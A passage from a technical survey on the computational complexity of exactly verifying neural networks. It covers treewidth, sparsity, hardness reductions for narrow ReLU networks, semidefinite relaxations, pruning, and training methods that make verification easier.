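This is a special case of a theorem about integer programs, which ask for whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. For a neuron h with threshold T and whole-number weights w, two inequalities are enough:

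w·x ≥ T − M(1 − h) and w·x ≤ T − 1 + M·h,

where M is a large constant. Both contain only the neuron and its direct inputs. Joining all variables that share an inequality therefore gives back the interaction graph. According to *An Algorithmic Theory of Integer Programming* (2019), it follows from an algorithm by Freuder that integer programming is FPT in the treewidth of this graph plus the number of values per variable. Jansen and Kratsch proved it again in *A structural approach to kernels for ILPs* (2015). The result also holds for polynomial constraints, as *Threshold Treewidth and Hypertree Width* (2022) explains, so the neurons can have more than two output levels. Exact verification of quantized networks, whose neurons take one of q values, is therefore FPT in q plus the treewidth.

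### Large fan-in and large weights

A small treewidth implies a small fan-in. A neuron and its 784 direct inputs form a group of 785 vertices that are all connected to one another, so the treewidth is at least 784 and the bound on the table's size is 2^785 entries, even for binary values.

One way to avoid this is to compute the weighted sum as a series of running totals, adding one input at a time. Each step involves only the old total, the next input and the new total. If the weights are whole numbers whose absolute values add up to W, and the inputs are 0 or 1, each running total takes at most W + 1 values.

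*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) uses this fact to convert a neuron into a decision diagram, a graph that gives the neuron's output after testing the inputs one by one in a fixed order. For m inputs, the diagram has O(mW) nodes, where W also includes the absolute value of the threshold. With 784 inputs, weights of 1 or −1 and a threshold of 0, the bound is on the order of 615,000 nodes. If the weights need not be whole numbers, the bound is O(2^(m/2)), which for 784 inputs is on the order of 10^118 nodes.

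Real weights can sometimes be replaced with whole numbers without changing the neuron's behaviour. In an example from the paper, a neuron outputs 1 when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52, which for binary inputs is equivalent to A + B − C ≥ 1. In general, Shi and colleagues multiply the weights by a constant and drop the decimals. The diagram then exactly represents the neuron with whole-number weights, but that neuron may behave differently from the original.

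Combining the diagrams of all the neurons gives a circuit for the whole network, but the bound for a single neuron does not apply to it. Shi and colleagues have to convert this circuit into a more restricted form, which can be exponentially larger. Their method works for networks with hundreds of inputs, compared with dozens for an earlier method. If the conversion succeeds, many questions become easy to answer. For example, if the result is a decision diagram, finding the smallest number of input flips that changes the classification takes time proportional to the diagram's size.

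Running totals also help verify narrow binarized networks, whose weights and activations take only two values, such as −1 and 1. With d inputs and n neurons in the first hidden layer, a verifier can add the inputs one by one and track n totals, each with at most d + 1 values. There are at most (d + 1)^n combinations of totals, and each hidden layer has at most 2^n possible outputs. Verification of binarized networks is therefore in XP with respect to width. If each neuron has fan-in at most s, the first bound falls to (s + 1)^n, and the problem is FPT in width plus fan-in. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) proves a similar result for computing SHAP values, which divide a network's output among its inputs. For binarized networks, this problem is in XP with respect to width and FPT in width plus sparsity. With unlimited width, it is NP-hard even for one hidden layer.

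The size of the sums in the constraints matters for integer programs in general. An integer program's incidence graph has a vertex for each variable and each constraint, and an edge between each variable and every constraint it occurs in, so a constraint with many variables does not by itself force a large treewidth. But integer programming is NP-hard even when the incidence graph has treewidth 3. *An Algorithmic Theory of Integer Programming* reports that it becomes fixed-parameter tractable if the parameter includes both the treewidth and a bound on every partial sum that can occur in a constraint.

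Small weights alone don't provide such a bound. *Integer Programming and Incidence Treedepth* (Eiben, Ganian and colleagues, 2020) proves that integer programming is NP-hard even when no coefficient exceeds 1 in absolute value and the incidence graph has treedepth 5 (treedepth is a stricter measure than treewidth). If all variables were 0 or 1, the partial sums could not exceed the number of variables, and tracking running totals would solve the problem in polynomial time. The hard cases must therefore contain variables with very large ranges.

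### Why real values break the method

The same difficulty is worse in a ReLU network, because its neurons can take infinitely many values and the tables have to describe sets of points. Suppose a₁ and a₂ can take any value between 0 and 1, and b₁ = max(0, a₁ − a₂). After dropping a₁, the algorithm has to store all possible pairs (a₂, b₁), which form the triangle 0 ≤ b₁ ≤ 1 − a₂. In general, the stored set is a union of polytopes. If the algorithm keeps the best output for each entry, the table is instead a piecewise-linear function. The number of pieces can double with each layer.

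For example, on inputs between 0 and 1 the function

t(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½)

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying it L times gives a sawtooth like Telgarsky's, with 2^L straight pieces, using two neurons per layer. Suppose that a third neuron in each layer carries the original input x along because later layers need it. The table must then record how the sawtooth's value depends on x. With 30 such layers there are only 90 hidden neurons and the treewidth is at most 5, but the table has about a billion pieces.

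This doesn't rule out a more compact way to store the same information. But Bournez and colleagues proved that verification is NP-complete at width 4 even with a single input, so if P ≠ NP, no representation can make dynamic programming run in polynomial time on all such networks.

### How four neurons per layer encode a formula

The proof encodes a truth assignment in the base-4 digits of the input, with 1 for true and 3 for false. For two variables, "A true, B false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16.

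In the base-4 code, a first digit of 1 puts x between ¼ and ½, and a first digit of 3 puts it at ¾ or above. The gap lets a ReLU network, which computes a continuous function, change its output gradually from 1 to 3. A function that equals 1 up to ½, 8x − 3 from ½ to ¾, and 3 from there on gives the correct first digit for every valid code. Multiplying x by 4 and subtracting that digit moves the next digit to the front. Ordinary binary digits would not work because the first one jumps from 0 to 1 at x = ½, which no continuous function can do.

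To check a clause, the network goes through all the digits and appends each one to the end of the code after using it, which restores the original input by the end of the clause. A second value, p, records the result. The network replaces p with 3/4 + p/4 at the start of each clause and subtracts 3/4 at the first true literal. In base 4, this inserts a new first digit after the point in p, which is 3 if the clause is violated and 0 if it is satisfied.

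The table shows the input 7/16 for the clauses "A or not B" and "not A or B".

| Step | x afterwards | p afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start first clause | 7/16 | 3/4 |
| A is true, which satisfies it | 13/16 | 0 |
| B is false, already satisfied | 7/16 | 0 |
| Start second clause | 7/16 | 3/4 |
| A is true, no help | 13/16 | 3/4 |
| B is false, no help | 7/16 | 3/4 |

The final p is 3/4 because the second clause fails. For 5/16, which encodes "both true", p ends at 0. These calculations need only three neurons per layer, so the problem is already NP-complete at width 3 if only valid codes are allowed as inputs.

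To detect invalid codes, the idea is to apply the following function F once for each variable:

F(x) = 4x − 1 for ¼ ≤ x < ½, F(x) = 4x − 3 for ¾ ≤ x ≤ 1, and F(x) = 1 otherwise.

On a valid code, each application of F removes one digit, and removing the last digit gives 0. For example, 7/16 becomes 3/4 and then 0. An invalid first digit gives 1, and the value stays there because F(1) = 1, so only valid codes end at 0.

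F jumps at ¼ and ¾, so the network uses a continuous version that replaces each jump with a steep ramp of width ε. The ramps create extra zeros, but each lies within ε of a valid code with v or fewer digits. Another part of the network fills in missing digits with 1s. For example, with two variables, an input just below ¼ may give 0, and the network then treats it as the code for "both true". The remaining error is harmless if ε is small enough, even though the clause-checking layers may amplify it greatly.

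The final output is the number of violated clauses plus the result of the validity test. The network counts the 3s in p to find the number of violated clauses, and a fourth neuron in each layer carries the validity result past the clause checks. If the formula is satisfiable, some input gives an output of 0. Otherwise, the output is at least ½ for every input between 0 and 1.

For v variables and m clauses, Bournez and colleagues set ε to 4^−(m² + m + 2mv + 2v + 2). With ten variables and ten clauses, ε is about 10^−200, and the ramps have slopes of about 10^200. Such a number takes only a few hundred digits to write, so the reduction still runs in polynomial time. But a 32-bit floating-point weight cannot exceed about 3 × 10^38, so the networks in the proof use far more precise weights than ordinary trained networks. They are also much deeper, with a number of layers proportional to mv.

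At width 1, each layer computes a monotone function, so the whole network does too. With L hidden layers, the network has at most 2L + 2 linear pieces, which a verifier can list in polynomial time.

Width 3 remains open for arbitrary inputs. At that width, no neuron is free to carry the result of the validity test past the clause checks. Using this result as the starting value of p saves a neuron but gives wrong answers for some inputs close to codes that contain the digit 2. If inputs must be valid codes, only width 2 is open, and Bournez and colleagues conjecture that verification is NP-hard there.

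*Iterated Narrow Networks* studies networks of width 4 that run repeatedly on their own output, as a controller does in a feedback loop. Deciding whether such a system can reach a given set of states within T steps is NP-complete if T is written in unary, as a string of T marks. If T is written in binary, the problem is NEXP-complete and so requires exponential time in the worst case. Without a limit on the number of steps, it is undecidable.

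### Constant treewidth is not enough

To bound the treewidth of these narrow networks, we can make one bag for each pair of consecutive layers and connect the bags in order. Every neuron is then in a bag with all its direct inputs, and each layer appears in at most two bags, which are next to each other. With four neurons per layer, the largest bag has eight vertices, so the treewidth is at most 7.

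ReLU verification is therefore NP-hard even for networks with treewidth at most 7 and a single input, which makes it para-NP-hard in the treewidth.

Binarized networks differ because each neuron takes only two values, so four neurons have just 16 joint states. A ReLU's output can take many more values, which lets four ReLUs store an entire truth assignment in the digits of one number.

### Approximation on a grid

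A verifier can still use a small treewidth by rounding every input and hidden value to a multiple of some δ. Suppose that the absolute values of each neuron's weights add up to at most K. An error in one layer then grows by a factor of at most K in the next, so K bounds the Lipschitz constant of each layer when one measures a change by its largest entry. Rounding adds an error of at most δ/2 each time. With ℓ layers, the output changes by at most

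(δ/2)(K + K² + … + K^ℓ).

Let η be this bound, and suppose the requirement is y ≤ u and the input limits lie on the grid. If the largest output of the rounded network is at most u − η, the requirement holds for the original network. If it exceeds u + η, the grid input that produces it is a counterexample. Otherwise, the query remains undecided.

For K = 2, four layers and an error of ¼, δ must be 1/60. If each value lies in an interval of length 4, there are 241 possibilities for it. A table then has at most 14 million entries at treewidth 2 and at most 1.1 × 10^19 at treewidth 7. With eight layers, there are 4,081 possibilities for each value, and a table at treewidth 2 can have up to about 7 × 10^10 entries.

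The error bound can be loose because the Lipschitz constant of several layers together may be much smaller than the product of their individual bounds. But some dependence on how much the layers amplify errors is unavoidable. In the width-4 construction, the smallest output is either 0 or at least ½, so approximating it to within less than ¼ is NP-hard. Discretization fails because the clause-checking layers can amplify errors by a factor exponential in mv, so the grid would need exponentially many values.

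### Semidefinite relaxations that split along the layers

Small bags can also speed up sound but incomplete methods, such as DeepSDP, by Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas. DeepSDP replaces each ReLU h = max(0, z) with quadratic inequalities that hold for every z, such as h(h − z) ≤ 0. It then searches for nonnegative multipliers with which these inequalities together imply the requirement. Multipliers are suitable if they make a certain matrix Z negative semidefinite, meaning that v·Zv ≤ 0 for every vector v. Finding them is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem with a condition of this kind. The matrix has one row for each input and hidden neuron, plus one for constants, and the solving time grows at least as fast as the cube of its size.

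Most entries of Z are zero because the inequalities for a layer involve only that layer and the one before it. A graph can represent the nonzero entries. It is chordal if every cycle of four or more vertices has an edge between two vertices that aren't next to each other on the cycle. If the graph is chordal, Z is negative semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of smaller negative semidefinite matrices, one for each maximal clique (a set of vertices that all have edges to one another and that no other vertex can join). These cliques can also serve as the bags of a tree decomposition. *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) uses this decomposition for a related relaxation.

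Xue, Lindemann and Alur (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification*, apply it to DeepSDP. The safety requirement may link the inputs to the outputs, which closes a long cycle through all the layers and keeps the graph from being chordal, so they add edges from the last hidden layer to all the others. Each clique then consists of two consecutive layers, the last hidden layer and the constant, and the split problem is exactly equivalent to the original. A second version splits the matrices further, so that the largest contain only two consecutive layers and the constant. Every solution of this version gives a solution of the original, and they conjecture the converse.

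They tested both versions on a network trained to predict how a cart with a pole on top moves in one time step. The network has four inputs and four hidden layers of 40 neurons. To predict several steps, they connected several copies in a row, which made a very deep network, and then computed a bound on the cart's position.

| Time steps | Hidden layers | Rows in the full matrix | Rows in the largest block, second version |
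|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 485 | 81 |
| 10 | 40 | 1,605 | 81 |
| 30 | 120 | 4,805 | 81 |

If the time grew exactly with the cube of the matrix size, the blocks for 30 steps would take less than a thousandth of the time for the full matrix. On a server with 692 GB of memory, the unsplit program sometimes ran out of memory at three steps. On a smaller network with ten neurons per layer, it often ran out at eight steps.

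The measured advantage of splitting became less clear when Xue and colleagues used a software package to rewrite the unsplit program in an equivalent dual form. To their surprise, this often made the unsplit program more than ten times faster to solve, and they suspect that the dual form suits the solver's internal heuristics. In the tests with 40 neurons per layer and up to 30 steps, the rewritten program was consistently more than three times as fast as the first split version. It was also faster than the second split version on sufficiently shallow networks, but the second version scaled best as the number of steps grew.

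If the solver finds no suitable multipliers, the requirement may still hold. The survey *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization* (2021) describes the same limitation in a similar relaxation for an MNIST classifier with two layers of 64 neurons. A positive optimum proves robustness, and any other result leaves the question open. For networks of width 4, the second version's blocks have at most nine rows, and solvers can handle such programs in polynomial time to any fixed precision. But verification at this width is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can decide every query.

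Splitting by layers also doesn't reduce the work within a wide layer. Two consecutive layers of 1,000 neurons still need a block with 2,001 rows, no matter how many of the weights between them are zero.

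## Sparsity: what few nonzero weights do and do not give

Pruning can often remove most of a network's weights without hurting its accuracy, so sparsity is the easiest of the four parameters to achieve. It is also the least useful on its own for exact verification, which is NP-hard even when every hidden neuron has only two nonzero incoming weights.

### Hard networks with two weights per neuron

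A short example comes from the maximum cut problem, which asks for a division of a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each vertex and two hidden neurons for each edge, which together compute

max(0, x_i − x_j) + max(0, x_j − x_i) = |x_i − x_j|.

Soltanalian describes a network whose hidden neurons have no biases and only the weights 1 and −1. It has one input for each vertex of a graph, and its output is a sum over the graph's edges. If every input is 0 or 1, the inputs divide the vertices into two groups, and the output is the number of edges between them. Inputs between 0 and 1 can't give a larger maximum, because the output is a convex function of each input and so is largest at one end of that input's range. For a triangle the maximum is 2, since any division leaves at least one edge inside a group.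 Finding the largest output is NP-hard because it equals the size of the graph's maximum cut, which is NP-hard to find.

Verification over a box of inputs is easy when hidden neurons have fan-in one. Each hidden neuron depends on a single input, so the output is a sum of one-variable functions that a verifier can maximise separately. The problem becomes hard once neurons can combine two values.

Having few inputs and a small fan-in is not enough to make verification tractable either. In the clique reduction of Froese and colleagues, each hidden neuron has one or two incoming weights, all between 4 and 16, and a bias that grows at most with the cube of the number of graph nodes. Removing the biases adds one more weight per neuron. Verification is therefore W[1]-hard in the input dimension d even at fan-in two, and under ETH the exponent of the running time must grow in proportion to d.

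The output neuron in these networks sums the whole hidden layer, so it is not sparse. A tree of two-input additions can replace it, with biases that keep the extra neurons active on every input in a bounded set, as for the merged neurons in a reduced network. Every fan-in is then at most two, but the number of extra layers grows with the logarithm of the width.

Exact verification is FPT in the total number S of nonzero weights. A neuron without nonzero incoming weights is constant, so the number k of unstable neurons is at most S, and checking all 2^k combinations of their states takes at most 2^S·poly(N) time. This bound is not useful in practice, because even a small pruned network has thousands of nonzero weights. Under ETH, a much better dependence on S is impossible. Soltanalian's 3-SAT network has at most ten nonzero weights per clause, so the argument that excludes 2^o(k)·poly(N)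 time also excludes 2^o(S)·poly(N) time.

### Random noise does not remove the hardness

These constructions rely on exact relations between weights, which trained weights are unlikely to satisfy. Changing every weight slightly at random might therefore make the hard networks easy to verify. Smoothed analysis studies this kind of question by letting an adversary pick the instance, adding random noise to its numbers, and averaging the running time over the noise. Spielman and Teng used this approach in 2004 to explain why the simplex method for linear programs is fast in practice although its worst-case running time is exponential.

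Soltanalian adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2^−11, or about 0.0005, to every weight and bias, then clips the results to between −2 and 2 and rounds them to a fixed number of binary digits. This adds no connections, so the hidden neurons still have fan-in at most three. The theorem states that, unless NP is contained in BPP, no exact verifier has polynomial expected running time on the noisy versions of every such network. BPP is the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with error probability at most one third, and few researchers expect it to contain NP.

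The proof must show that the noise almost never changes the right answer. It starts from Håstad's two kinds of 3-SAT formula with m clauses. The largest output is 20m/60 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 18m/60 if every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. The output limit is 19m/60, so both cases are at least m/60 away from it, and this margin grows with the number of clauses.

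If noise changes a hidden neuron's weight or bias by δ, the output changes by at most 2δ, because the inputs lie between 0 and 1, a ReLU never enlarges a difference, and output weights are at most 2 after clipping. For output weights, the factor is ½ or ⅔ instead of 2. Over the whole network, these factors add up to at most 23m. The average absolute value of the noise is about 0.8 · 2^−11, so the expected total change is at most about 0.009m, roughly half the margin of 0.017m.

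Even when the total is below the margin on average, a particular draw could exceed it. This is unlikely because the total is a weighted sum of many independent terms, and such sums are rarely far above their mean. Soltanalian uses a concentration inequality for Gaussian variables to show that the answer changes with probability at most e^(−m/8). Copying the formula 64 times with fresh variables guarantees at least 64 clauses (m ≥ 64), which keeps this probability below 0.04%.

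A fast verifier for noisy networks would then solve the original problem. The algorithm builds the network from the formula, adds the noise, and runs the verifier for up to 100 times its expected running time. The time limit causes a failure at most 1% of the time, and approximating Gaussian noise on a computer adds at most another 1%. Even with the errors caused by the noise itself, the total error probability is far below one third.

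This argument works only if the margin grows. In a numerical test, Soltanalian combined up to 128 copies of a small network and measured the noise level at which the sensitivity bound still guaranteed the answer half of the time. This level stayed near 0.0011 when every copy contributed to the margin. When only one copy did, it fell from 0.0012 for a single copy to 0.0000085 for 128, because the other copies added noise without increasing the margin. A reduction in which satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas differ by a single clause would therefore fail under a constant amount of noise.

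The theorem concerns the worst-case starting network and does not predict how long verification takes on networks trained from data. It also does not rule out polynomial-time algorithms when the input dimension or the number of unstable neurons is bounded. The result comes from a July 2026 technical report by Soltanalian, the sole author, who acknowledges making substantial use of language models to explore the proof and draft the text. Each step of the proof is elementary enough for a reader to check.

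### What sparsity does change

Each linear program takes less computation to solve when the network is sparse. Solvers store only nonzero coefficients, so a layer with 1,000 neurons and 1,000 inputs contributes a million if it is dense but 20,000 if its fan-in is 20. However, there may still be 2^k programs to solve. Substituting out the stable neurons can also undo the saving. With fan-in 20, a neuron in the second layer can depend on 400 inputs and one in the third on 8,000, so a sparse network may become dense after substitution.

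Sparsity can also tighten bounds. If each input j of a neuron varies by up to r_j from a central value, the neuron's weighted sum varies by up to Σ|w_j|·r_j, and removing a weight removes its term from this bound. Suppose a first-layer neuron has fan-in s and random weights of either sign, and every input can change by up to ε. The largest possible change in the weighted sum grows like s, while the sum's typical distance from zero grows only like √s. The ratio of the two therefore grows like √s, and a larger ratio makes the neuron more likely to be unstable. Cutting the fan-in from 784 to 49 would divide the ratio by four. This is only a rough guide for pruned networks, because pruning usually keeps the largest weights and further training changes them.

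In deeper layers, interval bounds are loose when two inputs of a neuron depend on the same value, as h₁ and h₂ do in the max network. If every input and every hidden neuron feeds into just one neuron, the values entering a neuron depend on separate sets of inputs and vary independently. Interval bounds over a box are then exact, so a single pass through the network gives the true range of the output, for real values and any depth. But a network that never uses a value twice can compute very little, and one reused value is enough to make the bounds inexact.

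Zero weights can also split a network into separate parts, which a verifier can maximise one at a time. Soltanalian used this to find exact maxima for networks of up to 128 blocks, each with 32 ReLUs and three inputs. The largest network has 4,096 ReLUs and 384 inputs, but checking 8,436 candidate points per block is enough.

Random pruning rarely produces such a split. If each neuron has more than one connection on average, a random graph between two equally wide layers has one giant component containing a fixed share of all the neurons. At width 1,000, random pruning would have to remove about 99.9% of the layer's weights before only small pieces remained.

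### The treewidth of dense and convolutional layers

If a network doesn't split completely, treewidth measures how close it comes to doing so. In a fully connected network, the layer sizes determine the treewidth. All neurons in a hidden layer feed into the same neuron in the next layer, so they have edges to one another in the interaction graph. They also have edges to everything in the previous layer. Two consecutive hidden layers of width n, with another layer after them, therefore form a clique of 2n vertices, so the treewidth is at least 2n − 1. If the network has at most n inputs and n outputs, the treewidth is exactly 2n − 1, because a tree decomposition with one bag for each pair of consecutive layers has that width.

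The table gives the values for two benchmark families, assuming that no weight is zero, and for a single convolutional layer.

| Network | Size | Treewidth |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 inputs, six hidden layers of 50 | 99 |
| CORA (MNIST) | 784 inputs, seven hidden layers of 250 | 1,033 |
| CORA (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 inputs, seven hidden layers of 250 | 3,321 |
| One 3 × 3 convolution | 32 × 32 positions, 64 channels | 2,111 to 4,288 |

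Even if the ACAS Xu neurons took only two values each, a table for the dynamic program could have 2^100 entries, or about 10^30.

Splitting each weighted sum into running totals removes the edges between neurons in the same layer, but the treewidth is still at least that of the plain connection graph, which has one edge for each nonzero weight. This is because merging all the running totals of each neuron gives back the connection graph, and contracting an edge (merging its two ends into one vertex) never increases treewidth. For two dense layers of width n, the connection graph is complete bipartite, with an edge from every vertex on one side to every vertex on the other, and its treewidth is n.

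A convolutional layer has a more favourable structure because each neuron reads only a small window. Suppose the layer has a × a positions with c input channels, and each output neuron reads all channels in a 3 × 3 window. A verifier can sweep across the image one position at a time, using one bag per output neuron. Each bag contains the neuron and the input channels at the 2a + 3 positions closest to it in the sweep order, which include the whole window. The treewidth is therefore at most (2a + 3)c.

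The lower bound uses only the inputs. Neighbouring positions share a window, so the graph contains an a × a grid in which each point stands for c neurons, all connected to one another and to the neurons at neighbouring points. The grid has treewidth a, and replacing each point with c neurons raises this to c(a + 1) − 1. With a = 32 and c = 64, the lower bound is 2,111 and the upper bound is 4,288. Each side of the layer has 65,536 neurons, so a dense layer of the same size would have a treewidth of at least 65,536.

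The width of the sweep can grow in proportion to the number of stacked convolutional layers, since each bag has to include neurons from all of them. Many image classifiers also end with a dense layer. In the network of 6,244 neurons that Zhou and colleagues studied, the last two hidden layers have 2,048 and 100 neurons. If the connection between these two layers is dense, their neurons alone make the treewidth at least 2,147.

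### Why sparse graphs can still have large treewidth

Setting weights to zero removes edges from the interaction graph, but whether the treewidth is small depends on where the remaining edges are. For example, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, in which neuron i is connected only to inputs i − 2 to i + 2, has about 5,000 weights. Putting each neuron and its direct inputs in one bag, and arranging the bags in order, gives a treewidth of at most 5. If the same number of weights connects neurons at random, the treewidth is typically in the hundreds.

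The reason is that a small treewidth requires small separators. Robertson and Seymour proved that every graph of treewidth t has a set of at most t + 1 vertices whose removal leaves pieces that each contain at most half of the remaining vertices. In the banded layer, five consecutive inputs near the middle form such a separator. A random graph has many edges between any two large sets of vertices, so separating it requires removing a large share of its vertices. Sparse graphs with this property are called expanders.

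Eigenvalues turn this into a number. The Laplacian of a graph is a matrix with the number of edges at each vertex (its degree) on the diagonal, −1 for every pair of vertices with an edge, and 0 elsewhere. Its smallest eigenvalue is 0, and the second smallest, λ₂, is large if the graph is hard to separate. Gima, Hanaka and colleagues (2024), in *An improved spectral lower bound of treewidth*, prove that a graph with V vertices and largest degree Δ has treewidth at least

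V·λ₂/(Δ + λ₂) − 1.

The proof takes a separator S as above and groups the remaining pieces into three parts, none with more than half of the remaining vertices. Each vertex outside S gets an arrow of length 1 in the plane, with the same direction for all vertices in a part. Because no part is larger than the other two together, the directions can be chosen so that the arrows add up to zero. The vertices in S get an arrow of length 0. Each edge then contributes the squared length of the difference between the arrows at its ends. By a property of λ₂, these contributions add up to at least λ₂(V − |S|). Only edges between S and the rest have a nonzero contribution, which is 1, and there are at most Δ·|S| of them. So Δ·|S| ≥ λ₂(V − |S|), and solving for |S| gives the bound.

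For two dense layers of width n, the formula gives n − 1, one below the true value. For a sparse layer, suppose each neuron keeps s nonzero weights and each input feeds s neurons. The best expanders of this kind, called Ramanujan graphs, have λ₂ of at least s − 2√(s − 1), and large random graphs with equal degrees almost always come close to this bound. The table applies the formula to such a layer at width 1,000.

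| Weights per neuron | Share of weights left | Treewidth at least |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | 107 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 332 |
| 10 | 1% | 570 |
| 50 | 5% | 836 |
| 250 | 25% | 931 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 999 |

Removing 99% of the weights in this way reduces the treewidth by less than half. For a fixed number of weights per neuron, the lower bound on treewidth is proportional to the layer's width, so a layer of 10,000 neurons with ten weights each has a treewidth of at least 5,700.

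Standard sparse-matrix software can compute λ₂ and Δ for a pruned network. The bound can be very weak if degrees vary, because λ₂ is at most the number of vertices one has to remove to disconnect the graph (unless every pair of vertices is joined by an edge). A single neuron with one remaining connection makes λ₂ at most 1, and an isolated neuron makes it 0. Deleting poorly connected neurons before computing the bound avoids this problem. Removing vertices never increases the treewidth, so a lower bound for the well-connected core also holds for the full network.

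### Eigenvalues of pruned networks

Pruning methods don't remove weights at random, so pruned networks may not be expanders. Kalra, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Expansion in Pruned Recurrent Neural Network Layers Preserve Performance*, tested this in recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and feed their hidden values back into themselves. The networks had 128 hidden neurons and classified handwritten digits, small photographs and spoken words. As they repeatedly removed the smallest weights, Kalra and colleagues compared the second-largest eigenvalue of each layer's adjacency matrix (1 for every remaining connection, 0 elsewhere) with the limit for a Ramanujan graph. They used the average degree in that limit because neurons within a layer had different numbers of connections.

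In a simple recurrent network trained on digits, the recurrent layer reportedly stopped meeting the Ramanujan limit when 50% and 35% of its weights remained, apparently for two versions of the limit. If the degrees were all equal, the treewidth at these points would be at least 108 and 104, compared with 128 for the dense layer. In pruned layers the degrees differ, so these figures are estimates, not proven bounds. They are also of little use for judging sparser networks, because a layer that fails to meet the limit may still be a good expander.

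In the plots of Kalra and colleagues, accuracy stayed almost the same while the layers met the limit and started to fall once they no longer did. They therefore suggest using the limit to decide when to stop pruning. This is discouraging for exact verification, because the connectivity that seems to go with good accuracy also makes treewidth large. But the evidence is a correlation in small networks, and it does not show that a network with small separators must be inaccurate.

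They also computed a weighted version, in which large weights count for more. By that measure, the recurrent layer on digits met the limit until only 2.9% of its weights remained. Treewidth corresponds to the unweighted version, since a weight of 0.001 creates the same edge as a weight of 1. A verifier could drop very small weights only if it accounts for the resulting error, as with a nearly low-rank first layer.

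*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) introduced lottery tickets, sparse subnetworks that reach the accuracy of the whole network when trained on their own from their original starting weights. *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* (Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2023) studied tickets in small networks trained on tasks such as addition modulo 67. As the networks began to generalise, the average path between neurons became longer and adjacent neurons had fewer neighbours in common. Neither measure determines the treewidth. In a long chain of neurons, paths are long, adjacent neurons share no neighbours, and the treewidth is 1. Adjacent vertices in a random graph with three edges per vertex also share almost no neighbours, but the graph's treewidth is proportional to its size.

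### Removing weights or removing neurons

Unstructured pruning, used in these studies, sets individual weights to zero. Structured pruning removes whole neurons or, in convolutional networks, whole channels. The difference matters for verification because only structured pruning reduces the number of neurons.

Removing half of the neurons in each of two dense layers of width 1,000 keeps a quarter of the weights between them and reduces the treewidth of the connection graph from 1,000 to 500. Removing three quarters of the weights at random instead leaves the treewidth above 930. Removing half of a convolutional layer's channels also roughly halves its treewidth. Halving the width n divides the enumeration bound n^((ℓ−1)d) by 2^((ℓ−1)d), or about a thousand for two hidden layers and five inputs. If the share of unstable neurons stays the same, their number k also halves, so the number of cases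 drops to its square root.

Removing whole neurons is a much coarser operation than removing individual weights. *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning* (Ferré, Giroire and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simple task: approximating a single ReLU neuron with d inputs to within ε by deleting parts of a random network, without training. The network has one hidden layer and no biases. Deleting individual weights works if the hidden layer has on the order of d·log(d/ε) neurons. If all output weights are 1, deleting whole neurons fails with high probability unless the layer has on the order of d/ε neurons or a number exponential in d. With ten inputs, tightening ε from 0.1 to 0.001 doubles d·log(d/ε) and multiplies d/ε by 100.

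The proof follows the network's output along a path through the input space. Every hidden neuron that changes phase on the path puts a bend in the output, and the target has only one bend. When only whole neurons can be deleted, one remaining neuron must have its bend in almost exactly the right place, and the other bends must cancel out. Deleting individual weights is more flexible because it can move a bend. If the output weights are also random, Ferré and colleagues prove only a weaker bound in d, on the order of √d·log(d)/ε, with the same dependence on ε.

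These results are about random, untrained networks. People usually train the remaining neurons further after pruning, which can shift the bends and repair much of the damage, so the exponential gap need not appear in trained networks.

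## Training networks so that the parameters are small

The image classifiers in the earlier measurements had hundreds or thousands of unstable neurons, far too many to try all 2^k combinations. Anyone who can retrain a network can reduce this number by changing the training. Xiao and colleagues added four methods, one after another, to the training of an MNIST classifier. They counted a test image as proved if their MILP verifier showed that the classifier labels it correctly and that no change of up to 0.1 per pixel alters that label.

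| Training method | Test accuracy | Images proved | Mean solve time | Unstable neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s | 1,518 |
| + L1 regularization | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22.0 s | 505 |
| + pruning of small weights | 98.99% | 89.13% | 11.7 s | 503 |
| + ReLU pruning | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 s | 278 |
| + stability penalty | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.49 s | 101 |

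The first row covers only the first 100 test images, with a limit of one hour each. The other rows cover all 10,000 images, with a limit of 120 seconds each. A query that times out is counted in the mean as taking the full limit, so the first row's mean isn't directly comparable with the others. But a shorter limit could only have lowered the first row's 19%.

### L1 regularization

L1 regularization adds λ·Σ|w| to the training loss, where λ is a small constant and the sum runs over all weights. In the table, it reduced the number of unstable neurons by two thirds and lowered accuracy by 0.17 percentage points.

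Smaller weights also narrow the interval bounds. The widths compound from layer to layer, as Tsay points out in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026). If all neurons are active, halving the weights in five successive layers divides the interval width after the fifth layer by 32.

Narrow intervals alone do not make neurons stable. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a constant c > 0 and dividing its outgoing weights by c changes neither the network's function nor the signs of the neuron's bounds. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (Plate, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) chose these constants to minimize the sum of the absolute weights and biases. The average interval width fell by 61%, but the number of stable neurons stayed the same and the solve time fell by only 6%. L1 regularization during training does stabilize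 neurons, because it also makes the intervals narrow relative to their distance from zero.

Plate and colleagues measured this on networks with one to ten hidden layers of 25 or 50 neurons. Each network approximated one of three standard test functions with two inputs, and the solver had 300 seconds to find the network's smallest output over the whole input box. Finding this minimum verifies a lower bound on the output for every input in the box. Without L1 regularization, the solver finished 151 of 360 problems.

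| λ | Problems solved | Interval width | Stable neurons | Linear regions | Solve time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−7 | 287 | × 0.261 | +21 points | × 0.996 | × 0.280 |
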